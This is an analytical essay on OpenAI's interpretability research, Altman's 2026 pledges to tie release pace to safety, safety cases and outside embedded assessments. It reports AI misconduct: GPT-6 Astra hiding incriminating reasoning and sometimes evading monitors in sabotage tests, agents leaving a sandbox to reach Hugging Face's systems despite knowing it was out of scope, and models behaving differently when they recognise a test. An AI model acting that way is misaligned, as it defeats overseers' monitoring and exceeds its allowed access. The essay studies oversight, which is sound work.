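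The gap doesn't show that the newer models are unsafe, or that nobody at OpenAI has studied their internal activity. Companies publish late and keep some work private, and researchers often choose small models because they can run more experiments on them. But outsiders can't credit OpenAI for research they haven't seen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, opens with seven main points about behaviour, monitoring and security, none of which relies on an examination of the model's internal activity.

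In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI said that reading a model's chain of thought was "immediately useful" for spotting deception, while mechanistic interpretability had so far been less so. It also warned that relying fully on the chain of thought was "a brittle strategy". Ten months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These findings come largely from tests that asked for evasion, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra better aligned than Sol. Still, the company concluded that it needed ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. In 2023, Altman had wanted interpretability to serve that purpose.

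### How much interpretability can deliver

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, which is now only weeks away. Altman set no date in the statements above. OpenAI's published work is well short of Amodei's goal. Its best result concerns a fault that researchers already knew about, and nobody can say what share of a model's unknown faults the same method would find. Anthropic's researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June bulletin of early results, they ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. The bulletin is too informal to settle whether Anthropic will meet its goal.

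Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and the start-up Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the subject, thinks interpretability can win. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model and can repeat an experiment as often as their computing power allows, which biologists can't do with a living thing. This adds experiments to Altman's x-ray argument and makes it stronger, because Wang and colleagues turned the toxic persona up and down to learn what it did. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, so the field may have had too few people to show what it can do.

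Its main example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Goodfire suggests that better tools might have let them trace the problem to a specific change in the model. This is speculation, though Dupre la Tour and Mossing later found features behind a similar fault.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has lowered his hopes of fully reverse-engineering a model. In July 2025 he told Rob Wiblin that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In an essay that May, he argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools miss part of what a model computes, so finding no sign of deception doesn't prove there is none. For example, a deceptive plan could be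 in the activity that the GPT-4 autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Nanda would use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

He also stressed that simple probes often beat more elaborate techniques. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's internal activity. In *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's interpretability team compared probes with asking a language model a question in plain words, and found that the two together worked better than either alone. This gives some support to Altman's view at Davos that asking a model is useful, but also shows that examining its internal activity adds something.

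Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda. In a 2025 commentary, they called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided because they think large models are too complex to explain from the smallest parts up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true, writing that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

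Much therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviours are controlled by a few parts that people can find or are spread through the whole network. The toxic persona finding supports the optimists' view, because one feature out of 2.1 million had a large effect on GPT-4o's behaviour. But the bad training in that case was brief and narrow, so it left an unusually clear trace. A model that learned to hide its aims over months of ordinary training might leave no such clear trace, and researchers would have no honest copy to compare it with.

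Researchers may be able to detect when a model is lying without explaining the whole model. According to Axios, Google DeepMind wants its tools to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". This goal is narrower than tracing every circuit, and it targets the weakness that OpenAI reported in Astra.

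## Altman's 2026 statements that safety should set the pace of releases

Altman had tied OpenAI's pace to safety before 2026. At the TED conference in April 2025, TED's head, Chris Anderson, asked him how a company could safely release agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant online. In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman calls agents the most consequential safety challenge OpenAI has faced and says "we are gated on our ability to make progress" on it. His reason was largely commercial. People won't use an agent that might empty their bank account, so "a good product is a safe product". This argument holds for faults that customers can see, but it gives a company much less reason to look for an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching.

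Altman did not mention interpretability at TED, but one exchange raised a related question. Anderson showed him a cartoon that ChatGPT had made of Charlie Brown thinking of himself as an AI. Altman said there was "really no way to know" whether the model was thinking the idea or had just seen it many times in its training data, and added, "if you can't tell the difference, how much do you care?" The difference probably matters little for a cartoon, but it matters much more when a model says that it will follow instructions.

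Anderson also asked why members of the safety team had left. Altman pointed to OpenAI's track record, as he had in Geneva. Anderson objected that a track record isn't enough when the technology's power is growing exponentially.

### The July incident and the September statements

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

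Altman described this as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). It is mixed evidence on whether people need interpretability. Investigators could tell from the chain of thought of at least one agent that it knew it was overstepping, so they did not need to look inside the models to learn this. In the passage Axios quotes, the agent noted that the action was outside its intended scope, then carried on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. But the investigators read this afterwards, and an outside investigation had so much material that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

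On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote in a preview of the model that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". This is a different admission from the one he made in Geneva, because someone could understand every circuit in Astra and still not know how it will affect the job market. Readers could easily confuse the two in Axios, which quotes the sentence in a column about companies that don't know how their models think.

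The next day he told Axios that he suspected OpenAI's pace would from then on depend on "how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He also said that things had gone "quite well so far" and that OpenAI had better tools for the challenge than before, though Axios quotes no examples.

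The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* interprets the remark about pace as "a promise to release more slowly than capability allows". That seems too generous. "I suspect" introduces a prediction, and Altman may have meant only that safety problems would force OpenAI to slow down. A promise would have to apply even if OpenAI's safety work stalled and a competitor kept going.

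Altman came closer to stating a rule in an interview that Fortune published on 15 September. According to Fortune's summary, he says that OpenAI needs a credible safety case before it trains or deploys a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with what they intend. Thompson had asked in Geneva only about releasing models, but Altman's condition now covered training too. That makes sense because the agents in July caused harm during a test.

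Two weeks after the interview, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set a softer standard. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, but for now the company treated those as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Without full safety cases, OpenAI must either stop training or accept something less as credible. It evidently chose the second, which Altman's word "credible" allows.

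### What interpretability would add to a safety case

In Geneva, Altman had told Thompson that a better understanding of models could help developers "make and verify safety claims". A safety case consists of such claims, so by his own reasoning interpretability should have become more important. But he doesn't mention it in the September remarks that Axios quotes, and it isn't in Fortune's summary of the safety case he wants. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, but not interpretability.

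A developer can try to make the case without it. The developer can keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and show that the model doesn't get out. It can also plant misbehaviour and show that its monitors catch it, and report good results from behavioural tests of alignment. By autumn 2026, all of this evidence had become harder to get or to trust.

Altman discussed the problem of sandboxing superhuman models in October with John Collison, the co-founder of Stripe. The summary of *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) calls it "an unsolved safety dilemma". Developers put a model in a sandbox because they don't yet know whether it is safe, but a more capable model is more likely to escape during the test.

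Monitoring depends heavily on the chain of thought, and Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the lack of insight into model reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". The worry is that a model's thinking could move into a hidden layer that nobody can read. OpenAI replied that this has not happened with Astra and that the drop in written reasoning was unintentional. It also disputed a report in The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's thoughts less transparent.

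Behavioural tests also have a weakness, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. The evaluation company Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Interpretability might help researchers check for this. If they could find the features that respond to signs of a test, they could suppress those features and rerun the test to see whether the model still behaved well.

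Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made a similar point on the day of Altman's Astra preview. Axios quotes him as writing that alignment auditing is "starting to get really hard" and that auditors will need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has invested heavily in interpretability, but Hubinger was describing a problem for the whole field, including Anthropic.

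Interpretability techniques can only partly address some of Altman's worries. He is more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025. A year later he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). If a model slowly shifts the opinions of millions without planning to, researchers who search its internal activity for a plan will not find one.

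### The talks with Goodfire

Altman's reported conduct suggests more interest in interpretability than his public statements do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that he and other OpenAI leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire. They talked while OpenAI's staff were investigating how its AI had caused that summer's security breaches. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, adds that he was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, used to work at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2023 paper on the neurons of GPT-2.

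A company that considers paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, presumably expects the research to be useful. It may also have other motives, such as hiring scarce researchers or keeping them from a rival, since Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors.

OpenAI and Goodfire have publicly confirmed an arrangement smaller than a purchase, in which Goodfire staff will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will do this, and Goodfire announced the arrangement too. The account of a possible purchase relies on The Information's reporting. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

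According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor, debug and align training runs. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. This matters for a safety case because a contractor can improve a model, but the public also needs somebody who will say so if the evidence is poor.

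The other three assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR, a non-profit evaluator, will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including behaviour that the company's own tests missed.
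- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI says these first assessments complement its safety cases, which gives interpretability a modest place in the process. It also means researchers will examine the internals of models in training, whereas OpenAI's published work had dealt with older or very small models.

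### Access for outsiders and the dismissed researchers

On 12 September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics say the November programme falls well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx says that the assessors' access is narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they "tell you what you're missing".

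OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Altman told a Semafor conference that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable". In an earlier interview with POLITICO, he backed outside testing but insisted that testers keep to confidentiality agreements, according to the digest in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

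Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but said that no law he knew of protects disclosures to private safety groups.

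Nolan also thinks the researchers probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection, and notes that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what they had shared. She still finds the episode awkward for OpenAI, which was punishing unapproved contact with safety groups just as it was starting to invite them in. One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He has an obvious grievance, but critics who never worked at OpenAI have made the same complaint about access.

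### What OpenAI did about its pace

OpenAI released Astra the day after Altman spoke to Axios, which is the most obvious objection to his September statements. The release does not contradict them, because he was talking about what would happen "from here on", but it means that only OpenAI's later conduct can show whether the company follows them. The Next Web suggests that warnings also help the company, because it is harder to legislate against a business that warns about its own products.

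Some of that evidence supports him. In the POLITICO interview, he disclosed that OpenAI had held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed an internal alignment evaluation. The company also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. That document sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does about them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI gave something up to take these steps, so they are stronger evidence than an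 interview. But it took them after things had gone wrong, which is a weaker standard than requiring a developer to make a safety case in advance.

Outsiders have had some chance to check the monitoring. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment. Nolan reports that OpenAI had earlier let in METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research for six days, after the Hugging Face incident, and that critics thought METR got too little time and access.

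At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading laboratories agree on limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. The emphasis had shifted since August, when Altman worried about AI escaping control but also about frightened people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in …* (2026).

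Under the proposal, a laboratory would have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Constantin points out that the two men didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't comply. They did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest tracking capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity doesn't measure whether monitoring still works. If monitoring means reading the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of its reasoning could reach the threshold without being more capable. The same threshold would allow a much more capable model if researchers learned to read the model's internal activity instead.
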